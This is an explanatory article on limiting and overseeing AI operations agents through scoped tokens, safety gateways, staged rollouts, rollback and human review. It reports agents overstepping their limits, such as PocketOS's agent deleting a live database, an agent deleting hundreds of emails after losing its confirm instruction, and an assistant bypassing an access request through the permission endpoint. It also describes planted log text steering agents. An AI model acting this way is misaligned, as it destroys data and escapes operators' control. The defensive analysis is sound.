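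AIOpsShield suits faults better than intrusions. An agent can usually repair a database without knowing what a customer typed, but a security agent may have to read a suspicious email or web address because that is the evidence. The same is true of support tickets, where the customer's own words describe the problem. In OpenSec, where agents had to read such material, planted text that fitted the context influenced their actions in 15% to 25% of incidents.

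Limiting the agent's permissions works even when an attacker's planted explanation has completely deceived the model, because an agent that can't install software can't install a vulnerable version. Instructions alone don't reliably enforce such limits. When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, most models almost never ran a planted command, but Llama still tried to in 30% of trials. A read-only token would have blocked those attempts.

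Permissions can't stop a deceived agent from giving bad advice. Pandey and Bhujang's model had no tools, yet it could have led an analyst to ignore a real attack. Filters are therefore useful even for read-only agents. Canale's rule that the riskiest alerts go to an analyst regardless of the model's output would also help.

An attacker can also exploit the permissions an agent does have. An attacker could stop the online shop's sales without breaking into the checkout servers if planted text persuaded the security agent to isolate them. The shop could let the agent isolate employees' laptops but require an analyst to approve isolating a checkout server. If the agent were then deceived, a few people would lose some hours of work, but the shop could keep selling.

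## What should an agent be permitted to do?

An engineer can tell the online shop's agent never to delete anything, or can give it a token that doesn't allow deletion. The first is an instruction, which joins the rest of the text the model reads and which the model will usually follow. The second is a permission, and the API checks it on every request, whatever the model has decided:

```
DELETE /volumes/orders-data

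403 Forbidden: this token lacks the permission "volumes.delete"
```

The agent would get this reply whether it had misread its instructions, believed a false explanation in a log or guessed the wrong volume.

Instructions can also drop out of the context. *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, a public comment sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how Meta's director of AI alignment gave an agent full access to her email in February 2026 and told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its context, and it deleted hundreds of emails. The account is secondhand, but any long-running agent has to condense its context at some point, and a token without permission to delete emails would still have prevented the deletions after the instruction was lost.

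Leaving a dangerous tool off the agent's list is not enough if the agent can reach the API another way. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. After a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself by calling the permission endpoint directly. Meesala (2026), in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, similarly notes that MCP isn't a security boundary. The server behind the tools sets the limits, for example through the credentials it holds and the requests it refuses.

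Operators still need instructions for preferences that permissions can't express, such as trying a restart before a rollback.

### Forty volumes, eight or none

Suppose the shop keeps its data on 40 storage volumes, 32 for the live shop and 8 for staging. A test database has filled its volume, and an engineer asks the agent to enlarge it. The engineer could supply any of three tokens:

| Token | Volumes it reaches | Volumes it can delete |
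|---|---|---|
| Account-wide, every operation | 40 | 40 |
| Staging only, every operation | 8 | 8 |
| This task only: read and enlarge one volume | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose the agent decides to delete a volume and start again, much as PocketOS's agent did. With the account-wide token, it can delete any volume it identifies, and four out of five hold live data. With the staging token, the shop could lose only test data. With the task token, the API rejects the request. A narrower token doesn't make the model less likely to make the mistake, but it limits the damage.

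The zero in the table covers only one operation, though. If the agent also has the database's password, it can delete every database table on the volume without deleting the volume itself. It could also enlarge the volume a hundredfold and leave the shop with a large bill, unless the permission sets a maximum size.

The staging token protects the live shop only if the two environments are separate. If a live program stores its files on one of the eight staging volumes, an agent with the token can delete those files too. Keeping staging and production in separate cloud accounts, with separate credentials, makes it much harder to set up such sharing by accident.

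### Where four limits overlap

The token is only one of the limits an operator can apply. An agent's effective permission is the set of actions that all of the relevant limits allow:

```
effective permission =  what the requester may do
                     ∩  what the agent's role allows
                     ∩  what the task needs
                     ∩  what current conditions permit
```

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action has to appear in all four sets. Suppose an engineer on the checkout team asks the agent to deal with slow servers in one of the shop's two data centres during the evening rush:

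| Action | Requester | Role | Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the servers' logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Restart one server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Move all traffic to the other data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it is nearly full | Refused |
| Delete a server's volume | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change the payroll database | No | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

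According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google assesses the risk of each proposed action based on ongoing deployments, active incidents, the time of day and how much more unreliability is acceptable for the service. Moving traffic away from a group of servers might be low-risk on a normal afternoon but high-risk during a regional peak.

The permissions a task needs are the hardest to define. An organization can list the engineer's rights and the agent's role in advance, but when an alert fires, nobody knows yet whether the repair will involve a restart, a changed setting or a new route. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose an open question to industry about how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions can't be fully predicted.

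A workable approach is to give the agent read-only access at first, then grant it permission for a specific change once it has a diagnosis. A person or separate software must grant that permission. If the agent could define its own task, a planted log entry that led it to install an old version of a program would also lead it to request permission to do so.

The API also has to check these limits at every request. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on permissions vendor Permit.io's site, cites scenarios from a US National Security Agency advisory in which a system checked permissions only at startup and attackers then used rights that should no longer have applied.

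### Acting as a person or as itself

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an engineer's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, reports that people commonly hand their own credentials to agents. The agent can then do everything the engineer can, and the log records its actions, including its mistakes, under the engineer's name.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google prohibits agents from using their developers' standing credentials (those the developers hold all the time), since a single bad prompt could then bring down Google's services worldwide. Instead, each agent has its own identity and gets permissions when it needs them. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, takes the same view in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges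 or roles."

An agent with its own identity can act either as itself or on a person's behalf. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, bases the choice on whether the agent is working for the whole company or a single employee. An agent that sorts support tickets serves the whole company, so it acts only as itself. An agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer should attach the engineer's identity to each request, and can then do only what both the agent and the engineer are permitted to do.

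| | Own identity only | Own identity plus the requester's |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Responding to alerts overnight | Enlarging a volume for an engineer |
| Upper limit | The agent's role | Whatever the role and the requester's rights both allow |
| Name in the log | The agent | The agent and the requester |
| Main weakness | Anyone who can influence the agent can use its role | A requester with very wide rights adds little protection |

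Biometric Update points to OAuth Token Exchange for the shared arrangement. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. A token issued through Token Exchange can record both the agent's and the engineer's identities, so the service that receives a request can distinguish the agent's calls from the engineer's.

When an alert starts the agent, there is no requester, so the effective permission depends on the other three limits. The agent's role for alerts should therefore be narrower than its role for tasks an engineer requests. It may also be narrower than an engineer's own role, which Meesala considers a good design feature rather than an inconsistency. AWS argues that least privilege is at least as important for agents as for traditional systems, because agents act faster and on a larger scale than people.

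Giving agents separate identities creates some extra work. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a discussion group at the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. Its list of risks includes identities that still exist after their agents are gone, unused credentials that an attacker could exploit, and agents that gain new abilities while their permissions stay the same. A company that creates a new agent for every incident needs software that deletes each agent's identity afterwards.

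### The confused deputy

Suppose a trainee in the shop's support team can read orders but can't change who has access to customer data. The shop's agent can, because engineers gave it an administrator's role. The trainee writes, "My manager is away and I need the customer database by tomorrow. Can you add me?" The agent sends the request under its own identity, so the API treats it as an administrator's request and gives the trainee access.

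Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a requester with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The trainee may have meant no harm, and the API's permission check worked correctly, but it checked the agent's permissions rather than the trainee's. The log would show only that an administrator had added a user.

Checking the trainee's rights as well as the agent's would stop this, because the trainee has no right to change access. Biometric Update's article describes a stricter version for a fictional employee, Emily, who wants to view a dashboard. Software confirms that she is eligible to ask and shows her exactly what the agent will submit. When she agrees, the software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action it permits, submitting a single request for viewing access. The agent can't grant the access itself, even if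 Emily persuades it to try. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

Checking the requester's rights doesn't prevent manipulation by someone else when the requester has broad rights. For example, an administrator might ask the agent to summarise support tickets, one of which contains a planted instruction to add a new administrator. The requester's rights and the agent's role may both allow that change. Limiting the agent to the permissions its task needs would block it, because summarising tickets requires only read access.

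NIST likewise relies on a combination of controls. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out ten principles for NIST in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, access decisions that follow fixed rules, and a separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try.

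### Credentials that expire and stay out of reach

A fixed API key works for anyone who has a copy. NIST notes that such a key doesn't prove who is calling, usually gives broad access, and often ends up unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that reads files and logs all day is likely to come across one, as PocketOS's agent did. According to the Kantara article, OpenAI's agents also found working credentials during the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and they shared access information with one another. Those agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, so they were more likely than a repair agent to look for credentials. But a repair agent can use a key it finds just as easily.

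Alternatively, a separate service can issue a credential when the agent needs it. The service checks the agent's identity and task, then returns a token that works for perhaps 15 minutes. An attacker who finds the token in a log the next day cannot use it. On AWS, a program can take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for it.

Short-lived tokens protect against theft much better than against the agent's own mistakes. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in seconds, so a 15-minute token with the same permissions would not have prevented this. Thakker also warns about refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new short-lived tokens. If the agent can read a refresh token, it effectively has a long-lived secret.

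Tying a token to its holder makes a stolen token harder to use. The Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard requires the caller to prove with each request that it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

It is safer still to keep the credential from the agent entirely and have a proxy add the token to each request, much as Cloudflare's MCP server does. But a proxy that adds a powerful token to every request can easily become a confused deputy itself. Thakker therefore recommends that a proxy identify each agent separately, give it only the permissions it needs, and contact only approved destinations. If all the agents share one credential behind the proxy, the cloud provider's log can't show which of them made a change. Thakker adds that storing secrets in a vault on the agent's own machine only moves them.

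None of this helps if the agent runs under an engineer's account on the engineer's laptop, where it can open any file the engineer can. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. For the storage task, the container would hold only the project's files, so the agent couldn't read a token stored in an unrelated file.

### Rules that name the action, the object and the environment

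The service that issues tokens needs rules to follow. Ji and colleagues built their benchmark of vague instructions around a NIST model called attribute-based access control, in which a decision depends on the subject, the action, the object and the environment. For the storage task, the rule might be:

```
subject:      storage-agent, for engineer 118
action:       read, enlarge
object:       volume test-db-3
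environment:  staging, until 15:30
```

Leaving one of these out of a rule can make the rest ineffective. Railway's project tokens, for example, restricted the environment but not the actions, so even the narrowest token could delete volumes.

A specific rule can also catch the bad guesses that Ji and colleagues observed. If the engineer asks for "the old test volume" and the agent picks the wrong one, the API refuses the request because the rule covers only `test-db-3`. This works only if someone has identified the exact volume before the service issues the token. If the rule covers all eight staging volumes, the agent can still enlarge the wrong one. In Biometric Update's example, if two dashboards match Emily's description, the software asks her to choose one. It then uses the system's own identifier for that dashboard, which stays the same even if someone renames the dashboard.

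Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. An agent could edit an infrastructure file, but the edit would take effect only through the usual review and pipeline.

### What the identity standards cover

Much of what these rules require already exists in standards written for ordinary software:

| Need | Standard | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the program that is calling | SPIFFE | A cryptographic identity for each running program |
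| Record the agent and the requester | OAuth Token Exchange | A token that can name both |
| Limit a request to one action on one object | Rich Authorization Requests | A detailed description of the access wanted |
| Make a stolen token hard to use | DPoP | Proof that the caller holds the right key |
| Keep limits in place when one agent calls another | Transaction Tokens, still in development | A record of the original permission that travels with the request |

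These standards describe and carry permissions, but the shop still has to decide whether an agent should be able to restart its checkout servers.

NIST has moved quickly for a standards body. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's February concept paper drew around 650 emailed responses, and that more people wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines, which aren't specific to agents, on protecting tokens from misuse. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten of its October principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, described a similar gap in its reply to NIST: agent systems need fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

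The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the missing parts. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautions that the proposals before the IETF's OAuth group are at different stages, and that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that agent identity also came up at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, in the group on identity for running programs and in a session on tracing delegated actions. An operator can use the older parts of OAuth now, but should expect the methods for passing permissions between agents to change.

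### What narrow permissions cost

When the shop's alert fired at 14:05, about 600 shoppers a minute were trying to check out and 22% of checkouts were failing, or roughly 130 a minute. If the agent finds that the connection limit is wrong but has no permission to change it, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond, about 2,600 more checkouts will fail. AWS's agent had a smaller version of this problem when its list of supported operations did not include an ordinary firewall repair.

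The shop could reduce this drawback without giving the agent a permanent administrator role by letting it change the connection limit on that one database only while the checkout alert is active. The shop could also log every request the API refuses. If engineers keep making the same refused change by hand, and it keeps working, the agent's role is probably too narrow.

The permission system can also fail. As the Permit.io post points out, the operator must then choose between refusing every request, which halts critical work, and allowing requests without a check. A sensible compromise would be to let agents keep reading under their last known permissions and leave changes to engineers. The engineers would need an emergency login that doesn't depend on the broken system.

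Narrow permissions can still be dangerous in combination. Suppose the agent may read customer records to diagnose database faults, and may post updates on the shop's public status page. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let a deceived agent publish customers' addresses. Similarly, an agent that may edit the pipeline's files and start the pipeline can do anything the pipeline can, including deleting volumes, even if the agent's own token doesn't permit it.

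Reviewing permissions one at a time won't reveal these combinations. A role with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Few of these matter, so reviewers could look first for pairs that let the agent both read private data and send it out, or that let it use another program's rights. In MeriTalk's report, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommends dividing work among several agents, each with only the privileges its part needs. This helps only if the operator also controls what the agents send each other, since the one that reads customer records could pass them to the one that posts updates.

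Least privilege is easiest to apply to predictable tasks, which are also the tasks that least need an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, advises organisations to consider other solutions, which may carry less risk, for repetitive work. If the shop can list in advance every permission and step needed to enlarge a volume, a script could probably do it. An agent is more useful for working out why the volume filled up, which requires it to read widely. Broad read access carries fewer risks than broad permission to make changes, provided that the agent can't read passwords or customer records.

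## How can a change be checked, limited and undone?

Permissions determine which changes an agent can make, but a permitted change can still be wrong. The online shop's agent may be allowed to restart servers but restart a healthy one. To stop such a mistake from spreading, an operator can check the change before it takes effect, try it on a few machines first, limit how fast the agent works, and prepare a way to undo the change.

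### Google's safety gateway

Google's agents can't run commands on live services directly. They send each proposed change to a safety gateway, which Google calls Actus or the Actuation Agent. Despite the second name, Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe its limits as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules give the same answer for the same inputs. Suppose AI Operator wants to drain a failing group of machines, which means sending its traffic elsewhere:

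1. Actus gives the agent a filtered list of tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity.
2. The agent requests a drain. Actus fills in the missing details and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run to predict the plan's outcome and blast radius. Google requires every system intended for agents to support dry runs.
4. It confirms that the plan addresses an open incident and checks for other changes already under way.
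5. It assesses the risk. If the agent asked to act without approval (L3) and the risk score is too high, or live services are behaving abnormally, Actus lowers the request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
6. Actus makes the change and keeps querying the infrastructure to find out whether it worked.

For a drain, fixed software also checks that the remaining machines have enough spare capacity. It applies the same rules to engineers and agents, because Google wants to make it impossible for any caller to take down its services with its tools.

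Each check can stop some mistakes and miss others. For the online shop, they might be these:

| Check | Could stop | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered list of tools | Deleting a database, if no listed tool does that | Picking the wrong tool from the list |
| Dry run | Draining a group that doesn't exist | A problem that appears only under real traffic |
| Open incident | A change that nobody needs | The wrong change to a service that really is failing |
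| Other changes under way | Draining both data centres at once | A change that someone makes outside the gateway |
| Risk score | A drain during the evening rush | A harmful change that looks routine |

The check for an open incident would probably have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting the live database, but only if the agent had found no token that let it bypass the gateway.

Kubernetes' dry run checks whether the control plane would accept a request, but it doesn't start the program. If an agent proposes a release that crashes on startup, the dry run will still succeed.

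Engineers can also use what Google calls the "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. This would be valuable in a large outage, when many agents might react to symptoms of the same fault. But a pause doesn't reverse changes already made. If an agent has moved traffic from one group to another but hasn't yet added capacity to the second, the second group stays overloaded until somebody finishes or reverses the change.

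### Trying a change on a few machines first

In a staged rollout, the agent applies a change to a small share of machines, then to more only if the first ones stay healthy. Suppose a company has 2,000 machines, a new setting stops any machine that receives it, and engineers notice after 5 minutes. The company would lose 10,000 machine-minutes of work (2,000 × 5) if the agent changed every machine at once, but only 100 if it changed 20 machines first.

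Most of this saving disappears if the rollout widens before anyone notices the fault. Suppose the agent extends the change to 200 machines after 5 minutes and to all 2,000 after 10, but nobody notices the fault until minute 30. The company then loses 41,100 machine-minutes, compared with 60,000 if the agent had changed every machine at the start.

The first group also needs enough traffic to reveal a problem. If the shop sends 1% of its 600 checkouts a minute to a new release, the release handles 30 checkouts in 5 minutes. A bug that makes 2% of checkouts fail has about a 55% chance of causing no failures among those 30. The shop would have to wait about 25 minutes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

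Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect such waits to become a bottleneck as AI tools write more code, and they propose rollouts that software evaluates at "machine speed". But faster analysis doesn't make checkouts happen sooner. The software could use measurements that reveal more per checkout, such as response times, or the shop could send more traffic to the first group and accept a larger loss if the release is bad.

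Delay does more harm when the change is a repair. Suppose a fault has cut the output of all 2,000 machines by 22%. If a good repair reaches 20 of them 5 minutes before the rest, the other 1,980 lose 2,178 machine-minutes of work while they wait. But if the repair is bad and stops machines completely, trying it on 20 first saves the other 1,980 from losing their remaining 78% of output for 5 minutes, or 7,722 machine-minutes. Trying the repair on a few machines first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a bad repair is above 22%, which equals the share of output already lost.

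When a fault reduces output by only 1%, staging is worthwhile once the chance of a bad repair exceeds 1%. Staging therefore matters most in minor incidents, which are the ones Google lets AI Operator handle alone. In a complete outage, applying the repair everywhere risks little further loss, unless it could also destroy data.

Some changes can't be staged. The shop's orders database has one connection limit for all checkouts, so changing it affects every checkout at once. Staging also can't contain a change that makes 20 machines write wrong prices to a shared database, because the other 1,980 will read them.

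### Limits on how fast an agent can act

An agent can also do damage through many small changes. If the shop's agent misread a measurement and restarted a healthy machine every second, it would restart 300 in 5 minutes. A rate limit of 20 restarts in any 10 minutes would hold it to 20. A circuit breaker stops the agent from making changes when something looks wrong, for example after three repairs in a row bring no improvement. Google requires both for its agents, and engineers must be able to interrupt any action.

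Limiting the number of requests may not prevent serious damage, since PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a single request. A limit on restarts should apply to all agents together, because 50 agents that may each restart 20 machines can restart 1,000 between them. The number of restarts also understates their effect, because other services depend on whatever is restarting. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) analysed records of requests between Alibaba's services and found that restarting one service would affect a median of eight, and 177 in the worst case.

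Limits can also delay good repairs. If a bad release breaks 500 machines, an agent restricted to 20 restarts every 10 minutes needs about four hours to restart them all. An engineer, but not the agent, should be able to raise the limit for a single incident.

### What a rollback can't restore

Rollback works best for settings, such as the shop's connection limit. Other changes leave effects that no API call can remove:

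| Change | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Add copies of the checkout program | Remove them | A small bill |
| Charge a customer twice | Refund one payment | The customer was short of money for a few days |
| Email customers that their orders are cancelled | Send a correction | Some have already shopped elsewhere |
| Print a password in a public log | Replace the password | Whatever a thief did with it first |
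| Delete data | Restore a backup | Everything since the backup is missing |

At 600 orders a minute, restoring an hour-old backup would lose about 36,000 orders.

A refund is a compensating action, one that offsets an effect without erasing it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a database technique that splits a long job into small steps and gives each step a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, software compensates for the first three. The paper warns against simply telling an agent to clean up after itself, because the model then has to infer the data it needs, such as the number of the booking to cancel, from its context.

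*AtomicFaaS* (2026) describes a more dependable method. Separate software records each request before forwarding it, then adds the reply, which contains details such as the booking number. If the system crashes before the reply is recorded, the record still shows that the request may have been carried out. The design also delays actions that can't be undone but can wait, such as sending a confirmation email. The shop would therefore email customers only after the rest of the job had succeeded.

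*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that changes are harder to undo when several people or agents are working at once. Suppose the agent raises the connection limit from 20 to 100, and an engineer then raises it to 150. If the agent undoes its change by restoring 20, it also erases the engineer's change and brings back the fault. The API would refuse the undo request if the agent attached a revision number to it, as the shop's agent did with its original change.

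Undoing a program release can cause a similar problem, which Google calls the Intervening Pull Request Problem. (A pull request is a proposed edit to a program's code.) Suppose release 37 introduced a bug, release 39 fixed a security hole, and engineers notice the bug in release 40. Going back to release 36 removes the bug but reopens the hole. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend feature flags, which can turn off one part of a program without replacing the rest, and patches that an AI system writes during the incident. A flag is safer if engineers built one in beforehand. A patch written in a hurry is another new change, so it needs the same checks as the release that introduced the bug.

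Few designs for long-running agents address how to check, limit or undo a change. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

If an agent can reliably undo its changes, it can afford to try several repairs. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair agent on this principle. It records the system's state, carries out a repair of up to 20 commands, and then compares a severity score with the score from before:

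```
severity =  w1 × number of alerts
          + w2 × number of broken service guarantees
          + w3 × number of unhealthy machines

keep the repair if severity after ≤ severity before
otherwise undo every command in reverse order
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each problem counts. In one of the paper's examples, draining a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a defective release raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns the system to a severity of 15.

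Chen and colleagues call the rule transactional no-regression, and they prove that severity never ends up above its starting value. On every attempt, reading data doesn't change severity, STRATUS keeps a repair only if it hasn't raised severity, and undoing a repair returns the system to its earlier state.

The proof depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undoing restores the earlier state exactly, and no repair exceeds the limit on commands. STRATUS can enforce the limit, and a lock keeps its own agents from making changes at the same time, but the lock doesn't stop an engineer or a deployment pipeline from changing the system. Exact undoing is harder. STRATUS refuses destructive commands or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands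 and that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems.

The guarantee also doesn't cover severity during a repair. When the defective release raised the score to 30, the other agents saw only the 15 before and the 15 after, but customers would have experienced the higher severity. STRATUS would also keep a change that cleared an alert by deleting unprocessed orders, because the score doesn't count lost orders. A check immediately after the repair also misses faults that return later, as some did in InfraBench.

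Chen and colleagues tested the benefit of undoing on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 1 minute |
| Several attempts, without undoing | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Several attempts, undoing each failure | 9 | 14 minutes |

Retrying alone solved one more problem, while retrying from a clean state solved seven more. The exact figures are uncertain with only 13 problems, but the pattern makes sense because a failed repair leaves a second problem on top of the original. On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, 8 of them by restarting programs. The restarts happened to clear the artificial faults, but Chen and colleagues concede that they may not clear real ones.

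Clark and colleagues, some of whom helped develop STRATUS, later tested it in SREGym with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had the highest repair rate of any agent, which they attribute to its ability to undo and retry. But its rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1% when they added unrelated disturbances, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76% with the same model. One possible reason is that a passing disturbance raises the severity score just as STRATUS is deciding whether to keep a repair, so it undoes a good one. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, STRATUS repaired 59% without disturbances and 31% with them, compared with 74% and 77% for Claude Code. Claude Code, which lacks STRATUS's no-regression rule, coped better with disturbances and new kinds of failure, but the two agents differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that undoing is useless.

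Later designs try to keep a failed attempt from affecting anyone. *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's changes in a staging area until software commits them. In 15 scripted trials on files, it discarded failed work in a median of about 4 milliseconds. Staging suits configuration files, but it doesn't suit draining traffic from a live service, because the agent can't tell whether the drain helps until traffic actually moves.

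### Do fixed checks make an agent's mistakes harmless?

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that however fast AI models evolve, deterministic limits under human control will still restrict what they can change. This is plausible, but a change within those limits could still be unsafe.

In a study by Bindschaedler, agents using GPT-4 could request only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, draining its traffic or restoring its previous configuration. A small trusted program checked each request against fixed rules and a map of which services depend on each other. It blocked irreversible actions unless a person authorised them. In one of the versions tested, another language-model agent also reviewed each plan.

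| How the agent could act | Simulated incidents with harm | Live test incidents with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any command | 77 of 100 | 27 of 30 |
| Seven actions with fixed checks | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| The same, plus a language-model reviewer | 4 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

Harm meant errors or delays getting more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. Fixed checks prevented most of it, but in the simulation the agent still caused harm in 24 incidents through actions that had passed every check. Much of the remaining improvement came from the reviewer, which is a language model and can make mistakes. The simulation assumed that damage spreads widely, so 24% may be too high. The live tests in the table used a small application with ten services and found no harm in 30 incidents, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

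Fixed rules also depend on correct information. Bindschaedler's software builds its map by tracing requests between services, and it missed 6% of the real dependencies on the live application. When a system traces only half its requests, the software finds only 46% of the links. If the map lacks the link between the shop's checkout and payment services, the check will approve a restart that stops payments, even though it applies its rules correctly.

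The checks took a tenth of a second, but the language models took 13 seconds. For services that Kubernetes could restart by itself in about 10 seconds, using the agent more than doubled the recovery time, so it is better to leave those restarts to Kubernetes.

Google publishes no failure rate for Actus, so outsiders can't tell how many harmful changes it has let through, or how many good ones it has delayed by sending them to an engineer. Figures from other operators are scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research, reports that an operations agent called DualLane had 7.1% "agent-induced errors" after more than a year of use. The figure could mean 7.1% of all the agent's actions, which would be a poor record, or 7.1% of its failures, which would be a much better one. The review also found that every such report came from the operator that built the agent, and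 that none had been independently replicated.

### How AWS's conventional automation caused an outage

Replacing an agent with ordinary software doesn't remove the danger either. On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in AWS's automation cut off DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, in one AWS region. Thousands of sites and apps failed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

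The fault was in software that manages DNS, the system that translates a name into the network addresses of machines. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened:

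1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor applied its old plan over the newer one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update.

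Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand in a little over two and a half hours. But the whole disruption lasted more than 14 hours because other automation made things worse. The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to reconnect to so many of them at once that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the system's machines. Later, health checks failed on working machines whose network settings hadn't arrived yet, and automatic failover took capacity out of service until engineers switched it off.

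Several protections an operator might want for an agent were missing or didn't help. The three Enactors guarded against the failure of any one of them, but not against two interfering with each other. AWS makes a single DNS plan for the region, so the empty record affected everyone who looked up the address. AWS also had no limit on how much capacity failover could remove from one load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines. It said it would add a limit, and it disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

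A safety gateway can also act on an outdated check, as the Enactor did. If Actus checks spare capacity at 14:05 and an engineer approves the drain at 14:25, that capacity may no longer be available. The gateway should therefore repeat its checks at the moment of execution, as Bindschaedler's program does with a plan's stated conditions. Such a check would probably have prevented the DynamoDB outage by letting each update take effect only if its plan was still newer than the one it replaced.

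## What can people oversee, and who answers for the damage?

Automatic checks leave some decisions to people. When Google's safety gateway rates a change as too risky for an agent to make alone, an engineer has to decide whether the request is wrong even though it passed the other checks. Engineers can also watch an agent while it works or review its changes later.

### Before, during and after a change

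Suppose the online shop's agents propose 200 changes a day. The shop could use any of three kinds of oversight:

| | Approve each change | Watch and interrupt | Review a sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at catching | A wrong target or too wide a scope | A series of bad changes | Repeated mistakes and slow damage |
| Likely to miss | Faults that appear only under real traffic | A single fast change | Most one-off mistakes |
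| Time needed | 10 hours a day, at 3 minutes each | An engineer's attention whenever the agents work | 3 hours 20 minutes a day, for 20 changes at 10 minutes each |

People can stop a single irreversible change only if the agent needs their approval first. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone watching to react. Interrupting an agent works better when the damage builds up over time. If an agent restarts a healthy machine every second, an engineer who stops it after one minute spares 240 of the 300 machines it would have restarted in five minutes.

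A reviewer who checks changes the next day can't prevent harm but can see what each change did. A random sample of 20 changes out of 200 has only a 10% chance of including any particular one. If the agents made the same mistake in 10 of the 200, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them rises to about two in three.

ASD's ACSC recommends combining mandatory approval for some decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and later audits of changes that engineers can reverse. It also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

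Even careful reviewers approve some harmful changes. If 2% of the 200 daily proposals are harmful, reviewers see four harmful ones a day. If they catch 70% of those, an average of 1.2 a day still go ahead, or about 36 in a 30-day month, even though the shop spends ten engineer-hours a day on approvals.

### Do people read what they approve?

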